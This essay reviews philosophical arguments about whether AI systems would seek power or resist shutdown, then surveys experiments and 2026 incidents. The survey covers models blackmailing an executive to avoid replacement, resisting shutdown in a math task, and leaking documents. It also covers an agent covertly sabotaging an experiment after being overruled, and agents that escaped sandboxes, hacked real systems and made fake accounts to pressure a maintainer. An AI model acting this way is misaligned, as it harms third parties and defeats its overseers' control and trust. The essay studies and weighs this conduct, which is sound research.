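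This criticism of the bridge is fair but incomplete. People are the ones who would switch the machine off, so avoiding shutdown could itself be a reason to take power from them. Thorstad acknowledges that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to avoid shutdown. Whether they would depends on their situation. A robot that can hide a fault or copy itself elsewhere could stay on with far less effort than it would take to take over the world.

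### The rewards an agent could have had

Thorstad's third and most damaging objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, and a shuffled version of those values has no influence on it. He calls this the "motivational inertness" of the shuffling. For example, an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down, even though most ways of shuffling its values would make it stay on.

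The theorems are relevant only if the agent could easily have ended up with the shuffled values. Thorstad doubts that it could, and uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Half the ways of assigning those two values to the two acts favor robbery. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three-quarters of the assignments favor a crime, but the longer list has not made him any more likely to commit one. His upbringing didn't pick his values by shuffling them, and he thinks training won't pick a capable machine's values that way either.

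Defenders have tried to take training into account. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, describes a theoretical result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who consider only the goals that fit an agent's behavior in training. They argue that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is an improvement because it excludes goals that training would have ruled out. The argument still requires a reason to think that training is about equally likely to produce each of the remaining goals.

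Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine learning researchers, attacked that assumption in their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. The essay answers the argument that a trained system will probably scheme against its developers because many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behavior. They pointed out that similar reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Nearly all the functions that fit a set of training examples give wrong answers to new questions, yet trained networks often answer new questions correctly.

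Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings or programs, because training adjusts a network's internal settings. A simple rule can correspond to far more of these than a complicated one. For example, suppose programs are 20 binary digits long. A simple rule that uses 8 digits leaves 12 free, so 4,096 programs carry it out. A memorized table of answers that uses 18 digits leaves 2 free, so only 4 programs carry it out. If one simple rule and 100 such tables all fit the training examples, the rule is one of 101 functions but accounts for 4,096 of the 4,496 programs, or 91%.

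Hubinger defends counting arguments in principle, and he thinks a better count might still favor scheming. But he also concedes much of Belrose and Pope's point, because the number of possible bad goals doesn't show that a bad goal is likely unless we also know how easily training finds each goal. Nobody can yet calculate that for a large model.

### Asking a chatbot about curing cancer

Besides the theorems, Thorstad examines an informal argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the "argument from misalignment". Its premises are that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that such agents would probably seek power to a catastrophic degree.

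Defenders support these premises with two kinds of training failure. In the first, developers reward the wrong thing. One agent, rewarded when few tomatoes looked dry, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Russell imagines a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumors so it can run more trials. In the second kind, the system learns a goal that works in training but goes wrong elsewhere. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys, and in places full of keys it ignored the chests.

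Thorstad replies that a machine would make the mistake Russell describes only if it took instructions extremely literally. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he calls far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors, it refused and gave moral reasons. It also rejected hoarding keys.

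These answers make it less plausible that a capable machine would simply misunderstand its instructions, but they are weak evidence about what it would do. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous goal and, because developers reward models for answering moral questions well, 99% of the safe models and 95% of the dangerous ones give the right reply. A right reply then lowers the probability that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 9.6%. If half the dangerous models failed the question, a right reply would lower that probability to about 5%. The test is useful only to the extent that dangerous models answer differently from safe ones, and Thorstad observes that a system planning to disempower humanity would have a reason to hide its plan.

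The question was also hypothetical, so the chatbot's answer had no consequences. A better test would give a model a task, tools and a tempting way to break the rule, then record what it did. Thorstad's point that known training failures fall far short of catastrophe doesn't depend on the chatbot's answer, but small failures in weak systems don't show how bad failures in stronger ones could be.

### What an agent with random desires would do

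The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), grants Bostrom more than Thorstad does. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, assumes for the sake of argument that her desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably do. If Bostrom is right that most goals lead to the same means, Sia should probably pursue those means too.

Like Thorstad, Gallow argues that a useful thing isn't always worth pursuing, because pursuing it has costs. A common reply is that acquiring resources would cost a superintelligence like Sia very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says Sia's costs are low is already assuming something about her desires.

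To draw the desires, he assigns every possible future a score for how well it satisfies Sia. Every future has the same expected score, high and low scores are equally likely, and each score is independent of the rest. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, or a series of choices, three biases appear.

**Sia tends to leave less to chance.** In the version of the model where scores follow a bell curve, suppose their standard deviation is 10. The score of an act that leads to one future for certain also has a standard deviation of 10. An act that gives four futures an equal chance averages their scores, which cuts the standard deviation to 5. The two acts are equally good on average, but the best of several options usually has an extreme score, and predictable acts get extreme scores more often. In Gallow's illustration with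 three acts, Sia chooses the most predictable one about 38% of the time and the least predictable 29%. This tendency gives little support to Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. Making herself more intelligent might even leave more to chance, because she can't foresee what she would choose afterwards.

**Sia tends to preserve her desires.** Suppose she can keep her present desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. She then has three possible futures, two of which involve keeping her desires. If the scores she now gives the three futures come from the same distribution, the best future is one of those two with probability 2/3, so she keeps her desires with that probability. Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

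**Sia also tends to keep more choices open.** Suppose a different prize is on offer each day for ten days, and taking one ends the game. Sia takes the first prize only if she likes it more than the other nine. The probability of that is 1/10, so she will probably wait.

Gallow shows that the third bias, toward more choices, can lead Sia to risk death, even though it resembles self-preservation. In his example, she chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Nearly all her possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so the bias makes her likely to play. He adds that a world without humans might offer her fewer choices, since other agents force decisions on her.

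An act may be unlikely even when an agent is strongly biased toward it. A person asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither. So Sia might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be very unlikely to do either.

The least convincing part of Gallow's model is its assumption that the scores are independent. Someone who loves coffee usually prefers more of it on both cloudy and sunny days, but in the model we can't infer anything about what Sia wants on a sunny day from her liking for coffee on a cloudy one. Money and energy are useful because ordinary goals have patterns that hold across many situations, and Gallow's method of drawing desires removes most of those patterns. His result is a strong objection to anyone who argues from complete ignorance of an agent's goals. It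 is a weaker objection to Bostrom's examples, such as making paperclips or calculating digits of pi, because these goals rank a vast number of futures by a single quantity.

Clark replies differently, arguing that one incentive doesn't depend on how anyone samples the goals. An agent with an unfinished task, like the coffee robot, does better if people are less likely to step in, provided it is certain of its goal and sees no value in being corrected.

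Clark argues that this holds even for many benevolent goals. Suppose a machine produces one unit of welfare for each of a million people, and ten overseers have a 1% chance of stopping it, which would lose all of that welfare. The expected loss is 10,000 units. Sidelining the overseers might reduce each overseer's welfare by one unit, or 10 in total. A machine that adds up welfare would therefore sideline them, though it would never destroy the people it serves. Clark exempts machines that are unsure of their goals, as in the off-switch game, and those with Thornley's incomplete preferences. He also concedes Gallow's point that showing the direction of an incentive without its size doesn't yield a prediction.

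### A million dollars for a stick of gum

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's argument as assuming that acting to acquire extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin thinks the argument's problems start with the word "promote". On the obvious view, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to come about. Sharadin asks what that likelihood should be compared with.

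Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. That alternative can't always be doing nothing. Suppose a job applicant will get the job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, yet it can't do better than itself. Sharadin rejects other fixed baselines for similar reasons.

He illustrates how this affects Bostrom's argument with the example of a man named Brett. Whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. That gives him a reason to prefer the first to the second, but it is no cause for alarm unless those are his only options.

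In the same way, extreme resources would serve almost any goal better than no resources. This is true but not very worrying, because an agent will rarely have to choose between the two. The worrying claim is that extreme resources serve almost any goal better than moderate ones, and Sharadin thinks this is false. For example, a dollar is as good as a million if he wants a stick of gum from the corner store right now, and a million might even hinder him if he wants to be middle-class.

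Bostrom could answer that extra money always helps a little, since a millionaire could send someone to another store if the first had run out. Sharadin suspects that any such reasons are extremely weak and that even a short delay could outweigh them, as with Mitchell's cup of coffee.

Open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, are a harder case for Sharadin's argument. He replies that Bostrom hasn't shown that most superintelligent agents would have such goals. He also distinguishes having vast resources from trying to get them, since trying to get vast resources is more difficult than trying to get modest ones and can fail in worse ways.

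The first reply is good, but developers choose goals that are useful to them, and a company may well want a machine that keeps increasing its profits. The second reply depends on the odds. Suppose a modest plan has a 95% chance of producing 100 digits, an ambitious one has a 10% chance of producing 10,000, and each produces nothing if it fails. The modest plan produces 95 digits on average and the ambitious one 1,000. Sharadin measures success by the probability of satisfying a goal, which works well for the gum example but poorly for a goal that can never be completed.

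Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. On this view, a larger bank balance doesn't promote his goal of buying gum, because it doesn't make the world more like one in which he has bought it. This blocks Bostrom's conclusion too easily, because earning the dollar he needs wouldn't count as promoting his goal either. Sharadin notes that supporters of this view usually combine it with a view about probability, which leads back to the comparison between moderate and extreme resources.

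### Giving up a goal

Of the items on Bostrom's list, Gallow finds the most support for goal preservation, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that a rational agent must preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality, and they argue that giving up a goal doesn't violate it.

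Suppose a robot plans to deliver coffee tomorrow but deletes that goal tonight. Southan and colleagues argue that it never fails to take a required means to a goal it has. While it has the goal, the time to deliver hasn't come, and by tomorrow it no longer has a goal that requires a delivery.

Their argument resembles an established philosophical view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*. On this view, someone who intends an end but not the necessary means can become consistent by intending the means, dropping the end, or ceasing to believe that the means are necessary. For example, someone who abandons the plan to run a marathon no longer needs to train.

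But the robot chooses whether to delete its goal while it still wants the coffee delivered. If it scores its options by that goal, keeping the goal gets one delivery and deleting it gets none, so deletion is a mistake at the time of the choice. Southan and colleagues reply that abandoning a goal can't make an agent fail at it while the agent still has it, because any failure comes later. That seems to confuse failing to reach an end with failing to take the means to it, and keeping the goal is a means of getting the coffee delivered. A traveler who throws away tomorrow's train ticket has made a mistake today, even though the train hasn't left.

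The argument by Southan and colleagues works for an agent that judges each future by the goal it will have then. But Omohundro's chess robot judges the future by its present goal, as do the agents in standard decision theory. Southan and colleagues are right that having a goal is not the same as wanting to keep it, and designers who want machines to accept correction could try to use that difference. It doesn't follow that a machine built to maximize one fixed quantity would let people change its goal.

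### When power does predict what an agent will do

Gallow and Thorstad find gaps in the case for convergent power-seeking, and Tarsney tries to repair part of it. He also draws an agent's goals at random, but he assumes the agent cares only about final outcomes, not how it reaches them. He requires that no outcome be favored in advance, that no pattern of preferences be ruled out, and that the agent not be indifferent among all outcomes, but he doesn't require the scores it gives different outcomes to be independent.

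Tarsney holds that an agent's power depends on the probabilities it can give to different outcomes. In the simplest case, one position offers everything another does and more. A random agent is then more likely to choose the first position, because it loses nothing and might gain. If the first position improves on the second in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

Survival is close to an example of this. A working machine can usually do nothing, which would leave the world much as it would be if the machine had shut down, and it can also do other things. Dreamland doesn't undermine this argument, because the argument doesn't count states. But ignoring a shutdown order and then sitting idle is still disobedience, so a machine that cares about obeying gives something up by staying on.

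The results also suggest how much an agent might risk for power. Suppose it values three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0. In a weak position, each outcome is equally likely, so that position is worth 0.5. In a strong position, the agent can give any outcome it chooses a 90% chance and the other two 5% each, so that position is worth 0.925. An agent in the weak position would then accept up to about a 46% risk of the worst outcome for a chance at the strong position.

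Most real choices involve tradeoffs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. A second lets it triple the weight of one, which gives that outcome a 25% chance and each of the others about 8%. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position because it can avoid that outcome entirely. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second because its chance of getting that outcome is 25% instead of 11%. Predicting which position a random agent would prefer therefore requires knowing which kind of agent is more common.

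The prediction that agents will seek power is much firmer when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents of the kind Tarsney studies would be tempted by that, unless they would have to give up a lot to try or their prospects are already good. In a world like today's, where even the most powerful people face strong rivals, he thinks knowing that many goals favor seeking power may be of little help in predicting how AI systems will behave.

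This brings the philosophical dispute close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Tarsney's theorems give much less reason to expect an AI system to try to gain absolute power if institutions keep every system far from it, but they become a serious warning if one system gets far ahead of everyone else.

Tarsney acknowledges that an agent might be averse to seeking power, but he suggests that, for someone who knows nothing about its goals, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction. This suggestion applies poorly to real AI, because developers know something about the systems they train and can try to instill an aversion. Tarsney also notes that power needn't come at other people's expense. If friends are ordering pizza and all of them will happily accept any toppings someone suggests, each has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when people want different things and won't defer.

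### Which step each argument reaches

Turner and colleagues support Goal Realization in the case of keeping options open. They derive Goal Pursuit only for agents that plan perfectly and whose rewards were just as likely to be assigned differently among the outcomes. Tarsney derives it for a broader class of random goals, but only where one position clearly offers more power than another. His result about near-absolute power comes closest to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, though he doesn't argue that an agent with such power would use it against people. Clark establishes an incentive to weaken human control but doesn't show that it would outweigh an agent's other reasons.

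Sharadin objects at the earliest step of the argument, denying that extreme resources help with most goals more than moderate ones do. Gallow accepts much of Goal Realization but finds only limited support for Goal Pursuit. Southan and colleagues challenge Goal Pursuit only for goal preservation. Thorstad makes a good case that neither the theorems nor the usual examples of misalignment establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. None of the four proves that AI systems won't seek power, and Gallow concludes that finding out whether they will requires careful empirical work on what future systems want, if they want anything.

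## What experiments and incidents show, and how skeptics read them

Researchers have begun to gather the kind of evidence Gallow asked for. Since 2024 they have tested whether language models interfere with their own shutdown, and in 2026 AI agents broke into real computer systems during security tests. Some commentators interpret these results as signs of a will to survive, while several skeptics think the machines are acting out stories that people wrote for them. Both explanations differ from instrumental convergence, which predicts that a machine will protect itself because shutdown would stop it from finishing a task.

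### Telling the explanations apart

A model that blocks its own shutdown might have a built-in drive to survive, or it might be trying to finish a task, as the coffee robot does. It might also have misread conflicting instructions, or it might be continuing a story suggested by its prompt, which is the role-play reading.

Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the test. If a model resists only when instructed to pursue a goal above all else, much of its motive came from the prompt. If rewording the instructions stops the resistance, a strong survival drive is unlikely. The most informative change is to remove the task but keep the threat. A model with a survival drive would still resist, but a model that had resisted only to finish its task would no longer have a reason to.

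In December 2024, Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI models, published an early test that does badly on the first of these checks. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers told a chatbot to advance renewable energy, said that nothing else mattered, and instructed it to repeat its goal at every step. A company email then revealed that the company no longer shared this goal and was therefore replacing the chatbot. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself to another server. The test showed that a model could connect its survival to its goal when the prompt strongly encouraged it to, but couldn't show how a model would behave with less encouragement.

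### Blackmail with and without a goal

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a larger set of tests that gave 16 models from several companies the role of an email agent at a fictional firm. The agent could learn from the firm's messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. In the main version, the researchers told the model to serve American interests, while the firm was adopting a more global outlook. They also closed off gentler options, for example by suggesting that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind.

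The researchers then removed the assigned goal in one version and the threat of replacement in another. The version without a threat instead gave the model a chance to leak confidential documents to a rival firm that shared the model's goal. The table gives the share of 100 runs in which each of five models took the harmful action.

| Model | Blackmail: goal and threat | Blackmail: threat only | Leak: goal only |
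|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

GPT-4.1 behaved much like the coffee robot. It blackmailed the executive when it had a goal to protect and almost never when it didn't. It also leaked documents to serve its goal when its own survival wasn't at stake. Claude Opus 4 is harder to explain this way, because it usually blackmailed the executive even without an assigned goal.

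In the version with only a threat, the emails also described the replacement as having the same priorities and better performance. An agent that cared only about its work should have welcomed such a successor, just as Bostrom's software can lose one copy without harming its goal if another copy keeps pursuing it. Suppose the old model would achieve 100 units of what it values, while the successor would achieve 110 if the description is true and none if it is false. Stepping aside is then better only if the model is more than about 91% sure the description is true.

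Some models' output did include such doubts, and one model wrote that the claim about priorities "cannot be verified". Others wrote only that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspects a mix of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup. This version is the study's best evidence for something like a survival drive, or for role-play, and its weakest for instrumental convergence.

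When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone and only one run ended in a leak, so the opportunity alone wasn't enough. They also gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals that conflicted with the firm's direction, and it leaked documents in at least some runs with every goal. The rate ranged from 84% when the goal was individual autonomy to 2% when it was to put ethical principles first. This fits Bostrom's claim that many goals can give an agent reason to use the same means, but it also fits Thorstad's reply that an agent's other values can stop it from using them.

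Explicit prohibitions helped less than one might expect. When the researchers added rules against using personal affairs as leverage and against disclosing confidential information, blackmail by Claude Opus 4 fell from 96% to 37%, and leaks fell from 96% to 75%. LeCun predicted in 2019 that simple terms in a machine's objective would prevent such behavior. He could fairly answer that a rule in a prompt isn't a term in an objective, which is one of his complaints about language models.

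The high rates don't measure how often a model would do this in practice. Anthropic's researchers repeatedly revised the scenarios to make Claude models misbehave, and at the time they knew of no such case in real use. Still, the rates show that harmless-looking business goals can lead a model to harmful means when the harmless ones are blocked.

### Shutdown in the middle of a math test

In a much plainer setting, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, asked 13 models to work through a list of math problems, using a command to request each one. As Thorstad describes the study, the models were told partway through that the next request would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in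 88% to 95% of runs. The highest rate of resistance in any condition was 97%.

Resistance to shutdown depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. Asking the models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team re-examined the behavior in 2025, starting with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem. Gemini complied in 7% of runs under the original instructions and in 84% when the prompt told it in advance to allow a shutdown. It complied in all 1,000 runs when the prompt said that shutdown came before everything else and that the model should keep requesting problems. The same wording eliminated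 resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

The team then told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, a threat that should provoke a survival drive if anything would. The models still complied every time, as they did in a version where the shutdown order came only after they had submitted their answers. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive.

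That is a convincing argument against a survival drive in this setting, but the coffee robot would have behaved the same way. A clear order to accept shutdown raises its penalty for interfering, and once the answers are submitted, it has no unfinished work to protect.

Ambiguity and instrumental reasoning are compatible explanations. The unclear instructions left the models free to put the math problems first, and a model that does so has a reason to block the shutdown. Palisade's researchers largely agree with DeepMind's on this point, since they also attribute the behavior to something like a drive to finish the task.

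This is reassuring to the extent that plain instructions work in general. If models reliably follow priorities stated in ordinary language, developers have an easy way to prevent shutdown resistance. But the instruction that worked was about shutdown, and somebody had to see the problem before writing it. A rule about shutdown might not stop a model from deceiving its owner to complete the same task, just as the penalty for disabling a human did nothing about the barrier around the switch. The DeepMind team doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere.

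Thorstad gives several reasons not to draw conclusions about catastrophe from Palisade's study. The models weren't doing anything that could cause significant harm, and a single study of a single task can't support broad conclusions. Most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4, and he thinks the results for the other 12 models might even count as evidence against widespread resistance.

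He is right about catastrophe, but he is too generous to the models on the more modest claim of Goal Pursuit, because two other models also resisted in most runs until someone told them not to. The study shows that some systems pursue a convergent means without anyone suggesting it, but that in most of them an explicit instruction easily outweighs that tendency.

### The case for role-play

An essay in Quanta Magazine argues that people have greatly exaggerated such results by leaving out the prompts. Its first example is a story about GPT-4 that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television. In his version, the model couldn't solve a captcha (a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots), so it hired a human worker and falsely told him it had poor eyesight. The transcripts show that the testers had told the model to hire a worker. They also gave it an account, a false name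 and a credit card, and reminded it of its task when it lost track. The lie was the model's own, but the essay points out that the internet is full of accounts of visually impaired people struggling with captchas.

The essay makes the same complaint about Hinton, who told an audience in London that a chatbot "really doesn't want to be shut down". In the Apollo test, a human had told the chatbot what to care about and how much. Mitchell told Quanta that these systems use language so well that people mistakenly believe they have a survival instinct. She wants researchers to study models rigorously, and expects this to become easier as nonprofits release models whose training data anyone can inspect.

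Boudry applies the argument to the blackmail test in his Human Progress essay. He says models are extremely good at continuing a narrative, and every detail of the test's story pointed toward blackmail. Sympathetic colleagues spoke of the agent's replacement as if a friend were about to die. Given that setup, he thinks it would have been surprising if the model hadn't produced what looked like a desperate attempt to save its life. He quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who compares a model that acts like a rogue AI in a story about one to a model that writes romance when placed in a romance novel.

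In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI scheming to the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied too much on anecdotes, read human traits into their animals and lacked a clear theory to test. On this view, a striking transcript is weak evidence of a hidden aim unless researchers can say what they would expect to see from a model without one.

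Anthropic's study does better by that standard than Boudry's description suggests, because it included control runs. When the researchers removed the threat and the conflict but left the affair in the emails, the model blackmailed nobody. A dramatic death scene can't explain the leaks either, because they happened in runs where the researchers guaranteed that the model would keep its position. Boudry could reply that the model still acted as each story suggested, turning traitor when its loyalties were divided and blackmailing nobody when there was no conflict. That may be true, but it makes the role-play reading hard to test, because almost any behavior fits some story.

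Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, it blackmailed in 55.1% of those where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being evaluated. This seems to count against the role-play explanation, because one would expect a model knowingly playing a role to blackmail more when it recognized the evaluation. But a character in a story also believes that the story is real, so unwitting role-play could produce the same pattern. The researchers add that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behavior.

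### What follows if the prompt supplies the goal

When Quanta asked Hinton about a survival instinct, he said that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realize it must survive to achieve "the goals we gave it", so it will make survival a goal even if nobody tells it to.

This is a good reply to the point that the prompt contained a goal. In Russell's example, somebody also asks the robot to fetch coffee, and the thesis concerns what follows from that request. Quanta Magazine concludes that there is no reason to fear that AI systems will develop a will to live and trick people to avoid shutdown, "Unless, of course, we tell them to." But in these tests the researchers gave the models work to do, as every owner of an AI agent does, and nobody told the models to value their lives.

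Even with Hinton's reply, the Apollo test is not good evidence about ordinary agents. Its prompt told the model that nothing else mattered, which removed the competing goals that might have held the model back. Thorstad objects that real agents have such goals, and a test that instructs a model to ignore them can't refute his objection. Palisade's test is more relevant here because it used a mundane task and no such instruction.

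Role-play and instrumental reasoning can occur together. A model might imitate a character who reasons that shutdown would ruin its mission, and then act on that reasoning. Boudry accepts that the result can still be dangerous. He calls current agents a "hot mess" and says that role-play functionally equivalent to deception is reason enough to deny them unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

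The difference matters more for predicting future systems. If a model blackmails because of cues in its prompt, developers can change that behavior by training it on better examples, and greater intelligence need not make the behavior worse. If it blackmails as a planned way to reach a goal, better planners should find such means more often. The most capable models in Palisade's tests resisted shutdown most, which slightly favors the second explanation. Later results from the blackmail tests fit the first better.

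### Other motives in 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They looked for new failures in newer models and found several, including models that secretly altered work, helped a user conceal fraud and mislabeled records to influence a later decision.

In one scenario, a research agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project leader had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done. Only one of the 11 other models interfered covertly, in a single run. Many of the others stopped or changed the experiment without permission but told the team.

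The agent was acting on an ethical objection. This doesn't look like self-preservation, and it worked against the assigned task. A skeptic will notice that the scenario supplied this motive too, since the agent learned of its earlier objections from messages the researchers had planted. Gemini said in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It interfered covertly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, so suspecting a test made little difference in this small sample. Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and that 20 runs per model are too few to rank them.

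Researchers at the University of California found that models sometimes act to protect other models from shutdown. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that the models may be imitating the way people protect loved ones and strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Protecting another model doesn't usually help a model with its own task, so this behavior fits imitation better than Omohundro's argument. It also suggests that machines can pick up something like a protective instinct from people without having evolved one.

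At least one AI agent has tried to coerce someone outside a laboratory, in a conflict that no researcher had staged. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The attack served the agent's task because it was meant to make him reverse the decision.

### Agents that attacked real targets

The incidents of summer 2026 were much more serious, though all the main ones happened during tests of hacking ability. According to *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026), OpenAI relaxed some of its models' usual safeguards in July and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the open internet. The isolation failed, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

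Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on July 30 and later found a fourth. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models were told during tests that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

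Anthropic's interpretation of the events changed over the summer. In July, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", Forkast reported. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) Anthropic also found no evidence that a model had pursued an independent goal, according to BTW Media. By September, it had judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

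An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is harder to blame on a false description of the test. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, deliberately giving them internet access. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs, out of 43, to Claude Mythos 5. If both counts cover the same runs, the other models did this once in 79 runs, which suggests that the differences between models mattered as much as the internet access.

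In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. AISI had set a task with no apparent solution, which it said pushed the models toward more transgressive methods, Cyber Daily reports. The testers also hadn't told the models to avoid manipulating people, because they weren't sure that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

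AISI then replayed the situation in simulation to find out why the model had acted this way. Mythos 5 might have made an honest mistake, since it often reasoned that the people it targeted were part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that its justifications for this belief were invalid. AISI (2026) reported that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the attack rate. When the researchers asked it directly, Mythos 5 often said that an attack would harm real people, yet it frequently attacked in the same situations. They found similar problems in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was particularly prone to them.

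The replays unavoidably used simulated targets, so a model that disbelieved the researchers would have been correct. This makes it hard to know whether Mythos 5 was indifferent to harming people or didn't believe what it had read. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their improvement is hard to interpret too. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right when the model's reasons are bad, because a model that can convince itself that its victims are imaginary could do the same outside a test.

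Thorstad asked GPT-4o a moral question but gave it nothing to do, so their conversation couldn't show whether the model would act on its answer. These experiments come close to testing that. Mythos 5 could often give the right answer about harm and still carry out the attack. This is evidence against the view, held by Mitchell and sometimes by Pinker, that a machine's understanding of human wishes will restrain it. The result doesn't refute Mitchell's claim about general intelligence, since she can deny that these systems have it.

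Neither organization's explanation involves self-preservation. According to AISI's account, reported by SecurityBrief UK, the agent persistently pursued its assigned objective and explored routes its operators hadn't intended, including deception. This reckless pursuit of a task supports the general idea behind instrumental convergence, that an ordinary objective can lead to harmful means nobody asked for. It is weaker support for Bostrom's list, because the assigned task was hacking and gaining access to computers was close to the task itself. The incidents don't show that agents with very different tasks would also seek that access, let alone show an agent trying to gain lasting power over people.

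### "Exactly what they've been asked to do"

In his October 2026 interview with Forlini, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about the incidents and called them "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents, and said many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity.

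LeCun's first remark is false if taken literally, because OpenAI didn't ask its agents to break into Hugging Face and AISI didn't ask for fake accounts. If he meant that the agents were pursuing the objectives people had given them, he was largely right, and AISI's description is consistent with his. In that sense, his remark is a good answer to people who think the agents developed a hostile will of their own.

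LeCun offered the agents' overly single-minded pursuit of their assigned objectives as a reason not to worry. This doesn't answer Russell's 2019 argument, because its premise is that machines will behave this way. Russell's coffee robot also does exactly what its owner asked.

His comment about sandboxes is a better argument. It treats the incident as a failure of human control, which is where he has always thought the solution lies. AISI, which investigated the incident, partly supports him, saying that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. But a sandbox mainly solves the problem for tests. An agent that manages a company's email has to reach the outside world to be useful, so its owner depends on how it behaves there. That is one reason AISI investigated the model's alignment as well as repairing its own security.

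LeCun's 2026 description of the sandboxes at leading laboratories as "horribly designed" is also hard to reconcile with his confidence in 2019 that nobody sensible would build a powerful machine without safeguards. He can argue that good containment is easy and that these companies were careless. But he and Russell disagreed partly about whether people will actually install safeguards that work, and here several capable organizations didn't. Russell made the same point using the example of Facebook and clicks.

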